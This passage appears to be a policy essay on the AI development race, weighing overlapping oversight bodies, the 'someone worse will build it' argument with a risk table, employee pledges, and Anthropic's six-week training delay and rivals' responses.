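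OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a real benefit, and a reason not to merge all the developers into one. But it isn't a reason to reject a common limit on how fast they develop AI, because companies can obey the same limit and still compete.

Power can also be divided among the overseers. Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya, argued late in her life that people waiting for one global treaty on climate change underestimated what many overlapping bodies could do. For AI, such bodies might include a federal agency, the states, the European Union, courts, insurers and independent evaluators. If three overseers each had a 40% chance of missing a dangerous practice, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. If they all relied on the same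 documents from the same company, the chance that all three would miss it could be close to 40%.

Amodei's legislative plan includes some of this overlap. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Overlapping bodies are weakest against a developer that can move out of reach of them all. Moving would be difficult for an American company for now, because the chips, customers and investors are mostly in places with functioning governments.

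### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The people in the AI race may seem blameless if the race is a trap. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz relays the writer Ruxandra Teslo's remark that some people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Many also say that quitting would make things worse, because a less careful developer would take their place. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz criticises him for ruling out strong action on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

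The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. A laboratory offers George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning wrongly ignored that George himself would be doing the work and that it would violate his deepest commitments.

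The argument can fail even if only consequences matter. Suppose a careful company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful company joins the race, the two companies are equally likely to win.

| Circumstances | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| The rival builds regardless, and neither changes its methods | 20% | 15% |
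| The competition raises the rival's risk to 30% | 20% | 20% |
| It also raises the careful company's own risk to 15% | 20% | 22.5% |
| The rival has only a 70% chance of building without competition | 14% | 15% |

The replacement argument works in the first row and fails or breaks even in the others. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic makes up for this by showing others how to be more careful. He says that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. People outside the company can't easily check this judgment, and the careers and fortunes of those making it depend on the answer.

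The industry's history gives more reason for caution. In a 2015 email that later came out in court, Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. People who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. The founders could reasonably cite their distrust of an existing developer, but every new company gave the others one more competitor to fear.

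The argument that someone else would build a dangerous AI anyway is strong only if a replacement is nearly certain to appear, would arrive just as soon, and would be at least as dangerous. Joining the race must also not make the other developers hurry. When all this is true, a builder bears much less responsibility for the existence of a dangerous AI, but it is still responsible for how it builds its own, including which tests it skips and what it tells the public. A developer that says it can't stop alone can still support a law that would stop everyone, share evidence of danger and accept inspectors. If it spends money to defeat such a law, it can no longer use the lack of one as an excuse.

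### One engineer, one company

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he stopped contributing to its work, but the company could hire someone else to do it. If only his replaceability mattered, his resignation would have made hardly any difference. It might even have done harm, since each worried employee who leaves makes the remaining staff a little more optimistic on average.

But a replacement can't take back what Coxon told the public. Alberto thinks safety concerns went mainstream after Coxon's post, and guests on ChinaTalk say famous singers shared it. The Hugging Face attack and anger about data centres were already drawing attention to AI, so it is impossible to say how much difference Coxon made. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, but he didn't give the resignation as a reason.

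Employees also have a collective action problem, because a company can replace one engineer who leaves, but several hundred leaving together could delay a model. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 people at the leading American companies signed a letter in July asking the government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In a stronger pledge, each signer would promise to stop work on self-improving AI if a certain number of people at rival companies did the same, so nobody would have to go first.

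Because Congress answers to voters, they may have more influence than engineers or executives. Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges Americans and their representatives to take control from the companies.

Companies sometimes follow one another's example. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, though it delivered less. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's influence, so the claim needs outside confirmation, but the mechanism is plausible. It should work best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap.

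There is less evidence that slowing down spreads in the same way. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and it would be half of a three-month lead over an American rival. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, safety researchers have six months to prepare for progress that used to take a year, and the delay gives them back only about a quarter of the six months they lost.

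The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than people usually argue it would. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, or may have expected new rules to favour Anthropic, but they evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

OpenAI called for limits the same day but did not announce a matching delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had, the day before, credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's performance. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready in January. Its rivals could then match the delay or use it to get ahead, and their choice would be better evidence of what they want than their statements so far.
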